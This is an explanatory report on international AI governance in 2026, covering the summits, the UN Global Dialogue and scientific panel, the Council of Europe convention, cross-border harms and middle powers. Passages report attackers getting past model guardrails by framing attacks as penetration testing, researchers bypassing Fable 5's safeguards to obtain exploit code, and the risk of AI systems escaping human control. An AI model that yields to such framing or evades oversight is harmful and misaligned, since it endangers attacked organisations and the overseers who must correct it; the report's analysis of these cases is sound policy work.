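# Shared AI rules between states and the priority of national growth

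## What common AI rules are and where talks between states stand

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through national law, while companies in a few countries supply the most capable AI systems to the rest of the world. Since 2023 states have been discussing whether to also adopt a common framework, meaning a set of AI rules, standards or procedures that several states accept together, whether or not it is legally binding. Many of the states in favour are middle powers, which have real economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Those two countries, the great powers in AI, are home to most of the leading developers. Their governments have tended to follow a growth priority, which means they prefer faster AI development and adoption to rules that might slow them. By December 2026 the talks had produced a series of summit declarations,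 a scientific panel and an annual forum at the United Nations, and one treaty that had not yet entered into force.

### Forms of common framework

A leaders' declaration is a text that heads of government or ministers endorse, usually at a summit. It records shared aims but creates no legal duty, so governments can agree on one quickly and drop it easily.

A technical standard is narrower and specifies how to test, document or label an AI system, so that regulators in one country can use results from another. Engineers and officials write standards in specialised organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency). Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a Costa Rican proposal for a minimum set of standards by 2027: shared terminology, comparable risk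 classes, consistent documentation, incident reports that different authorities can exchange, and evaluation methods that work in many languages.

A treaty is a written agreement under international law. Governments normally sign it first to show they intend to join, but it binds them only once they ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. An international body is a permanent organisation with members and a mandate. It may only publish reports, or it may also inspect sites on a member's territory, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. A bilateral understanding is an agreement between two governments, often on a single point and sometimes without a formal text. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

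### Legal force and enforcement

A rule has legal force if a state that breaks it violates international law. Enforcement consists of the rewards for keeping the rule and the penalties for breaking it. An agreement can have either without the other.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has drawn up a convention on AI. Once the convention takes effect, a party that ignores it will breach international law but face no fine, sanction or loss of benefits. Under the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, parties settle their disputes through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose.

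In finance, by contrast, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. Yet when it puts a country on its public list of weak performers, foreign banks tend to treat that country's customers as a risk, and the cost can be large enough to make governments change their laws.

The nearest equivalent in AI is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count 24 signatories to its nonbinding declaration. In July 2026 the US State Department nonetheless announced funding for the initiative, with awards of $1 million to $50 million for a system that speeds up shipments of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. The pilot is in Panama, and other members will follow if it works.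 This is weak enforcement because the rewards depend more on membership than on conduct, but states that stay outside do miss out on them.

### Frontier models, compute and who has them

Most of the proposed rules concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Compute is the processing power used to train or run models. Some rules apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation, because regulators can estimate how much computation a training run will need before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

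An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall copies after release, so such models are hard to regulate later. According to Chatham House, many countries that build no frontier models face a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones.

The United States holds most of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production data, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The UN's scientific panel reported that the two countries had roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Epoch AI had published the same split for May 2025, so the panel's figures were probably about a year old when they appeared. China's share is uncertain because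 customs records don't reliably capture smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

The United States also leads in data centres, with 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The gap with China is also wide in the size of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. The main exception to American dominance is manufacturing, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost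 every leading AI chip.

Investment is even more lopsided. The website *US vs China*, which draws on Stanford's index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude state funding, which plays a larger part in China.

The two countries are much closer in the quality of their models. The same website puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from at least 17.5 points three years earlier. Together, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg compiled from Epoch AI's database of notable models. A common framework that neither of them joined could still govern how other countries use AI, but it would cover very little of AI development.

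### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate in identifying the risks, but they placed no limits on developers. The summit also led to a regular scientific review under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries and international organisations, including China, backed its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the United States, which had supported the first, did not.

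The promises became more specific at Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration and agreed to link their national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. A larger group of ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk; China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the most concrete pledge of the series. They promised to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The pledge was voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds.

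The Paris summit of February 2025, which France chaired with India, shifted attention away from catastrophic risk. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the Delhi Declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The signatories included China, the EU and every member of the G7 group of large advanced economies. They endorsed wide adoption of AI and a broad sharing of its benefits, and described secure and trustworthy AI as the foundation for both. The frameworks they mentioned are voluntary and non-binding. This is probably why the United States signed, since the head of its delegation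 repeated his government's rejection of global AI governance at the same summit. Over the four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the subject moved from the dangers of frontier models to the spread of AI in general. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### The UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel

Each summit is hosted by one government, which invites the others. The United Nations has tried to make the talks permanent and open to all states. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two institutions for this purpose, neither of which may deal with military AI.

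The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, and delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD, a sustainable development institute, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

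Participants ranked their priorities differently. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

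The Dialogue was not binding. Its product under the resolution is a summary by the two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of emerging agreement they found: AI holds promise for development if states weigh its risks; gaps in infrastructure and skills determine who benefits; human rights and, above all, children need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Governments are unlikely to object to any of these, and they don't specify what anyone should do. The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger task, because its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings" on priority areas. The General Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue will continue after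 that.

The other institution is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The first members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and include researchers from Ethiopia, Cabo Verde, South Africa and Austria, according to the panel's preliminary report (2026). Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

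The panel's job is to assess existing research and publish one summary report a year, along with shorter thematic briefs. The resolution requires these reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel has no right to demand information from companies, test their models or inspect data centres, and governments have no duty to act on its findings. In the preliminary report of July 2026, the co-chairs declined to make any policy recommendations, saying these would politicise the evidence, though the resolution may not have required this much restraint. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

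Even a panel this weak divided the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but when it appointed the members six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. China, Russia and Washington's European allies voted for the appointments, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the member Russia had nominated, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

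### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these texts that states negotiated as a treaty. Its parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. They must adopt measures for transparency, accountability, privacy and risk assessment, including tests before first use where appropriate. They must also give people whose rights an AI system has violated a way to complain and obtain a remedy.

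The convention's obligations are firmest for public authorities and for private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's main chapters or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the chapters, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act. The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a frontier model and keep it for internal use, and the convention would not cover most of that work.

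Supervision is mainly national. Each party designates its own independent oversight body. It also reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot punish anyone. A party can leave by giving notice, which takes effect a little over three months later.

Even these duties are not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. It cannot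 enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so February 2027 is the earliest possible date.

By December 2026 states had stopped arguing about whether to discuss AI together, and even the United States had signed the Delhi Declaration and sent an official to Geneva. The EU, the developing countries of the Group of 77 and many middle powers wanted common frameworks with some control over how companies and governments use AI, while the United States would accept only voluntary cooperation. China supported the UN process and was founding its own AI organisation. It had also begun to settle a few narrow points directly with the United States.

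## The argument that national rules are not enough

Governments can already license, restrict or ban AI systems within their own borders, so supporters of a common framework have to explain what those powers leave undone. Their case has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI that people build or run in one state fall on other states.
2. The affected states cannot prevent those harms through their own laws.
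3. States acting alone spend too little on preventing them.
4. A shared rule can do better at an acceptable cost.

All four must be true of the same harm. If a harm stays within one country, or if the affected state can block it, national law is enough. If the burden of a shared rule would outweigh the harm it prevents, states do better to accept the harm. The argument therefore supports common rules only for some uses of AI. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) takes the same view. It notes that cooperation between states is complex and costly, and assesses nine areas of AI policy separately to find out where cooperation is worthwhile.

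### Cross-border externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that lets users make intimate images of people without their consent. The cost of developing the system doesn't include the victims' suffering. A cross-border externality is a cost or benefit of one state's conduct that falls on people in other states. A state's conduct here includes what it allows its companies to do.

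One country's AI rules can also help other countries. If one government makes developers test their models for hacking ability and fix the problems they find, banks in other countries are safer too. But the country that imposes the tests, and whose companies pay for them, gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose ten equal states are each considering a safeguard of this kind. Adopting it costs a state 6 and gives every state, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. Each state is therefore 5 worse off if it adopts the safeguard than if it doesn't, however many others have adopted it, while the other nine each gain 1. States that decide separately will not adopt it, and all ten end up with 0. If all ten adopt it, each receives 10 at a cost of 6, a gain of 4. An agreement can bring this about, although each state would gain more by staying out while the other nine adopted the safeguard.

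More generally, suppose there are N equal states, and each adoption costs the adopter c and gives every state a benefit of b. The states need an agreement when b < c < Nb, as in the example, where 1 < 6 < 10. If the safeguard cost 0.5, each state would adopt it without an agreement. If it cost 12, an agreement would be a mistake, because each state would lose 2 when all ten adopted it.

Real states are unequal, and a large one may get enough of the benefit to act alone. A state that received 7 of the 10 units would pay the cost of 6 whatever the others did. The United States may sometimes be in this position, since its government and companies have much to lose from cyberattacks. At the start of June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing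 AI cyber threats* (2026). Other countries would also benefit if the tests uncovered dangers.

But that order is voluntary, and governments have reasons to do less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safety measures could slow a country's AI development, and that governments will give this more weight if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. Companies may also move to avoid strict rules (regulatory arbitrage). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) noted that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and said this pressure could grow as AI improved. These are good reasons to expect too little spending on prevention, but they don't show how large the shortfall would be.

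### Which harms need international rules

In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose limiting regulation at first to three risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control of an AI system. Their proposal is for American law, but these are also the risks that a single country is least able to handle.

Cyberattacks that use open-weight models cross borders easily. Only the developer's home state can prevent a model's release. After release, users can remove the model's safeguards fairly easily, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of such models as a shared international concern. A country's ban on the model applies only within its own territory, so an attacker can operate from elsewhere.

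An engineered pathogen would spread like a natural one. AI tools for designing drugs could help someone make a virus more deadly or more contagious, and many of these tools are open source. William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, suggests a rule at a later stage, for the companies that make DNA to order. In *The Future of Multilateralism* (2026), Hague counts about 1,000 such companies, roughly two-thirds of them in nine countries that include the United States, China, India and the United Kingdom. If those nine agreed on screening requirements, a terrorist would find it harder to obtain the material, but the remaining third would still be a weak point. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the general problem that states with weak rules or little technical capacity can become unintended sources of harm, to which well-governed states remain exposed. Unlike the cyberattacks,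 an AI-assisted pandemic is still a prediction.

Loss of control means an AI system takes harmful actions and nobody can effectively oversee or stop it. This is the most uncertain of the three. If it happened, borders would offer little protection, because the system could act over the internet from wherever it was running. A government can keep a foreign model off its market, but that does not help if the failure occurs inside the developer's data centre before release. Outsiders know little about what happens there. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety work and oversight, so a foreign government would have to trust both the company and the AI systems that check its models.

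By contrast, a country can regulate AI in schools on its own. Its ministry of education can decide which tools teachers and pupils may use, wherever the developer is based, and a bad choice mainly harms its own pupils. The same is true of hiring bias. The employer and the job applicant are usually in the same country, so a court there can apply its discrimination law to the employer even if the software is foreign. Regulators in different countries would save effort by sharing their methods for detecting bias, but they do not need each other's permission to ban it.

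National rules can only partly address some harms. Applications in healthcare, finance and education around the world rely on a small number of models, most of them American or Chinese. A fault in one model can therefore affect many countries at once, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A government can require its hospitals to keep a backup system. It can also threaten to exclude the developer from its market, but that threat has little effect unless the market is large.

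### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The clearest observed case is a series of cyberattacks that became much more frequent in autumn 2026. Many of the attackers used ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security teams attack their own systems to find weak points. The user connects a language model and chooses a target, and ARTEX creates AI agents to investigate the target, break in and steal data. A Chinese engineer published the program in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers soon used it against banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan.

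The engineer withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several who were still offering it for download. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and security teams, so the count is not a count of attackers.

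The targets were in many countries. The security company CrowdStrike linked one October campaign to a group based in China. The campaign targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine of them. Microsoft found that another group, which it described as aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to attack customers of the American software company ConnectWise. In several cases this group gained high-level access to an organisation less than three hours after choosing it. The European Commission was also reportedly a victim.

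These attacks strongly support the first two premises. South Korea and Japan could prosecute hackers on their own territory, but they had no authority over the engineer in China or over most of the companies whose models were used. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, above all those in the DeepSeek Flash family. These models were capable and cheap, and showed no obvious guardrails when the user described an attack as penetration testing. Even the United States has struggled to find those responsible. In a broader warning on 5 December, the FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

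The attacks also fit the premise that states acting alone spend too little on prevention. China could have required stronger guardrails, but its own companies would have paid for them and foreigners would have received much of the benefit. There is no direct evidence that this is why China did not act.

It is less clear that a shared rule would have stopped the attacks. A duty to refuse hacking requests would work best when attackers use a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can close their accounts. It would be much less effective against downloaded copies. ARTEX also works with American models such as Claude and GPT, and Amazon found that some groups were stealing other people's access keys to pay for the computation. If an attacker works for a government, that government has little reason to enforce the rule.

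Shared procedures for investigation might be more useful against ordinary criminals. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes common methods for exchanging information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence. Its model is the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty.

### Objections and replies

A sceptic can accept that the attacks crossed borders but doubt that AI made much difference. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But the NCSC added that the attacks exploited weaknesses that were not new and that the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't get elsewhere. Serious international attacks also happened before such tools existed. In 2017 a self-spreading program disrupted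 hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. The official figures for 2026 are also vague, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported "numerous" incidents without giving a number or separating failed attempts from successful ones.

This objection lowers the estimate of the harm but does not eliminate it. AI agents run continuously at low cost, and they let people with little technical skill attack many organisations at once. More attacks mean more victims, even if each attack uses a familiar method.

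#### Better defences may be enough

If most attacks exploit known weaknesses, each country could protect itself by fixing them. The NCSC thinks that standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that security teams already know how to defend against these methods. The head of the NCSC said AI was also helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin's earlier article, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). Suppose a state in the ten-state example could get the same protection, worth 10, by spending 3 on its own defences. It would gain 7, more than the 4 it would get from the agreement.

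This is a serious objection for cyberattacks, at least for rich countries. But it depends on every hospital, ministry and supplier doing what experts have recommended for years. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable.

Access to the best defensive tools is also uneven. Early in 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. The company gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Chatham House warned that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity.

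The other two risks are also harder to defend against. Vaccines and early detection would reduce the damage from an engineered pathogen, but people would probably die before these measures took effect. There is no established defence against an AI system that has escaped control.

#### National variety lets states learn

Governments that set their own rules can learn from each other's experiments and copy what works, which casts doubt on the premise that states acting alone do too little. In the United States, for example, Illinois built on laws in California and New York and then became the first to require yearly outside audits of large AI models, according to Beier and MacCarthy. If those states had waited for a national rule, they might have had nothing to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists less experimentation among the drawbacks of international coordination, along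 with limits on sovereignty and long negotiations between countries that want different things.

Advocates of a common framework usually reply that it need not be uniform. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination doesn't require identical regulation everywhere, but does require attention to the gaps that arise when companies develop, deploy and use AI across borders. States could agree on minimum rules and remain free to adopt stricter ones.

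Learning from experience works only if the mistakes are small enough to correct. A country can reverse a bad policy on AI in schools, but not the release of an open-weight model or a pathogen. Beier and MacCarthy propose a similar division within the United States. Federal law alone would govern biological and cyber risks, while the states would keep their powers over consumer protection, local data privacy and liability.

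#### Early rules may fix mistakes in place

Compute thresholds show how quickly a rule can go out of date. The EU's AI Act and an executive order by President Biden both relied on them. Beier and MacCarthy call these thresholds arbitrary because they measure computing power, not risk. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, which a training threshold does not capture. A single government can correct such a mistake by changing its own law. If the threshold were in a treaty, all parties would have to agree, and any state that benefited from the error could delay the correction.

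The speed of AI progress is a good reason to keep technical numbers out of the main text of a treaty, and perhaps to give each rule an expiry date. It is a weaker reason to have no rules at all, because waiting is also risky. Evidence about new dangers tends to arrive slowly, while models improve from month to month. States could begin with duties likely to remain useful as the technology changes, such as reporting serious incidents to one another.

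#### Powerful firms may shape the rules

AI companies know far more about their models than governments do, and they have money and political access. At the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, heads of government met with the chief executives of a few AI companies. Some technology companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version of Trump's order on model testing that would have allowed a longer testing period. A single international rulebook would let such companies focus their lobbying on one set of rules instead of many. They might also support expensive requirements that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit law, which could reflect good faith, self-interest or both.

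National regulators also risk capture by the companies they regulate, and in one respect they are more exposed to pressure. A company can threaten to leave a country that regulates alone, but the threat is weaker if every likely destination has the same minimum rules. The risk of capture therefore bears mainly on who should write the common rules and how openly they should do it.

Hague raises a different doubt about the fourth premise. Hague supports shared norms and the agreement on DNA companies, but thinks a binding AI treaty would be virtually impossible to enforce and would restrain only the states that kept their word. If so, honest members would face the disadvantages in the ten-state example without most of the benefits. The objection is strongest for secret government programmes and weaker for commercial products that anyone can buy and test.

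### Trade and fairness

Advocates of common rules often combine this case with two other arguments that do not depend on AI harms crossing borders.

One argument concerns trade. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that national approaches tend to conflict, which causes difficulties for anyone who must follow more than one. A company that sells the same hiring software in ten countries may have to pay for ten sets of tests and documents if each country demands its own. Small companies may then decide that some markets are not worth entering. Shared standards would reduce this cost, and so would mutual recognition, in which each regulator accepts tests already passed elsewhere.

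The trade argument applies even to harms that stay within one country, such as hiring bias. But it doesn't establish how strict the rules should be. Ten countries could solve the trade problem by adopting the same weak standard, or none at all, without doing anything about pathogens or cyberattacks. A government that wants easier exports may therefore support common rules but oppose strict ones.

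The other argument is about fairness. AI affects billions of people whose governments have little influence over how companies build it, and many of those governments cannot afford to develop or test advanced models themselves. On this view, they deserve a voice in the rules and access to the technology because their citizens' interests are at stake, and they would deserve both even if AI were completely safe. Such concerns help explain why governments put capacity-building first in their submissions to the UN Global Dialogue.

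Sometimes the same policy serves both fairness and safety. If countries with little technical capacity can become sources of harm to others, then rich countries protect themselves when they help train regulators there. But the two goals can also conflict. Wider access to a model such as Mythos would let more countries repair their systems, and it would also increase the number of people who could steal or misuse it. Open-weight models raise the same problem because both poorer countries and criminals can run them without anyone's permission.

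## Why middle powers seek shared rules

Many of the governments that want shared AI rules are middle powers, which can afford to use AI widely but cannot build the best models. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) distinguishes middle powers from the least developed countries by their working economies and bureaucracies, which AI could transform.

### Which states are middle powers in AI

Britain and France are middle powers in AI but rank higher in diplomacy. According to Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment*, the World Economic Forum treats them as great powers because they have permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

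South Korea is near the upper end of the middle powers. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) reports that the country's science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. South Korea is also a leading maker of memory chips. Japan is strong in robotics and chip materials, but its main new model project will run on American processors. Canada has respected researchers and an AI developer, Cohere, but its market is small. The United Kingdom's most unusual asset is its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

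India has a huge number of potential users, which gives foreign companies a reason to listen to it. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy for data centres, but relies on American partners for advanced AI. The European Union can act like a state when it regulates its common market, but its members still decide much of its spending and foreign policy separately. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*

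### Exposure, dependence and influence

Middle powers face risks they do not create, as the cyberattacks on South Korean and Japanese banks in autumn 2026 showed. Governments worried about this want safety rules that bind developers in other countries.

Dependence on foreign AI is a separate problem. If hospitals, banks and ministries run on foreign models and chips, the supplier or its government can restrict access to that technology. A country that avoids foreign AI for this reason may fall behind those that adopt it. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, compares this dependence to that of American allies that bought the F-35 fighter jet but still need software updates that the United States controls. A government with this concern wants assured access, or at least a warning before losing it.

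Middle powers want both safety and a reliable supply of AI, and these aims can conflict. A rule that lets the developer's home government stop a dangerous model immediately would make other countries safer, but it would also make their supply less reliable.

The third motive is influence. A government that cannot build a frontier model may still help decide how companies test, document and sell one. The EU has tried to do this through regulation, and large American companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to its market. But Brookings argues that governments that regulate AI without independent capability remain dependent on others and can only manage that dependence.

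The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November 2026 (Government.nl) gives the clearest picture of the rules that some middle powers want. Its signatories are the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and improve the sharing of information about serious incidents.

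The developers also promised to keep mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The Council of Europe's convention largely omits this stage. However, the Paris Declaration is not a treaty, and it relies on national authorities to set or recognise the safety standards.

### The June 2026 suspension of two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

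At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to stop every foreign national from using two of its models, including Fable 5. The directive also covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, because it could not reliably check nationality in real time (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

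The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit. These results suggest that the directive kept little from foreign attackers, although Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in their outcome.

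Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

The government relaxed its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos to "certain trusted partners", in the words of a Commerce Department letter seen by Bloomberg and quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored access for some American organisations and kept negotiating on behalf of others, including its international partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

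By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models. OpenAI was also affected. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

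The scope of the order probably matters more to middle powers than the reason for it. It covered all foreigners, with no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access to the model too. The order took effect at once, so foreign companies had no time to find a substitute. Brookings concludes that a country can keep its formal sovereignty and still lose practical control over systems it depends on.

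Other governments continued to cooperate with Washington. The EU joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative on 25 June, while the controls were still in place, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina also signed that month. These governments had probably been preparing to join before 12 June, but the suspension did not stop them.

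Nor did the Paris Declaration address the problem five months later. It has no provision on how much notice a government should give before it cuts off foreign users, or what evidence it needs. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft something that might help: a common scale for the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The current proposal scores a technique on four points:

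- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it enables
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point, so a shared scale could make a similar order harder to justify. But the companies are writing the scale themselves, and the US government is unlikely to give up its power to act quickly on secret intelligence.

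### What leverage middle powers have

A middle power has leverage if it controls something a developer or a great power wants. It can use this asset to support a rule by setting the same condition for every supplier, such as a safety test before a sale. Threatening to withhold the asset altogether is more likely to provoke retaliation.

#### Market size

Governments can best support a rule by giving companies that follow it access to customers. Public authorities in the EU spend about 2 trillion euros a year on services, works and supplies, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP. Most of this spending is unrelated to AI, but even a small share could create a large market for models that meet a common standard. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit part of their public purchasing to agreed categories of AI and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. The proposal is meant to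 build up their own industries, but the same contracts could require safety tests.

A country that sets conditions on access to its market can still come into conflict with Washington. In February 2026 the State Department ordered its diplomats to lobby against foreign laws on how American technology companies handle citizens' data. The department warned in a cable that such laws would raise costs and cybersecurity risks, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination in public purchasing, with exceptions for security. A test that applies equally to American, Chinese and European models would be easier to defend than a preference for local companies.

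#### Lithography, memory chips and materials

The Dutch company ASML has the advanced technology for lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. A Dutch refusal to export these machines could badly damage the chip industry, but it would take time to affect AI developers because existing machines and data centres would keep working. The United States also has some control over this trade, because its export rules cover certain chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology.

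South Korea has a similar strength in high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors fast enough to avoid slowing them down. Japan, South Korea and Europe also provide wafers, optics and other chip materials. American companies would have trouble replacing all these suppliers. But South Korean memory makers need American customers, and all three economies need American processors.

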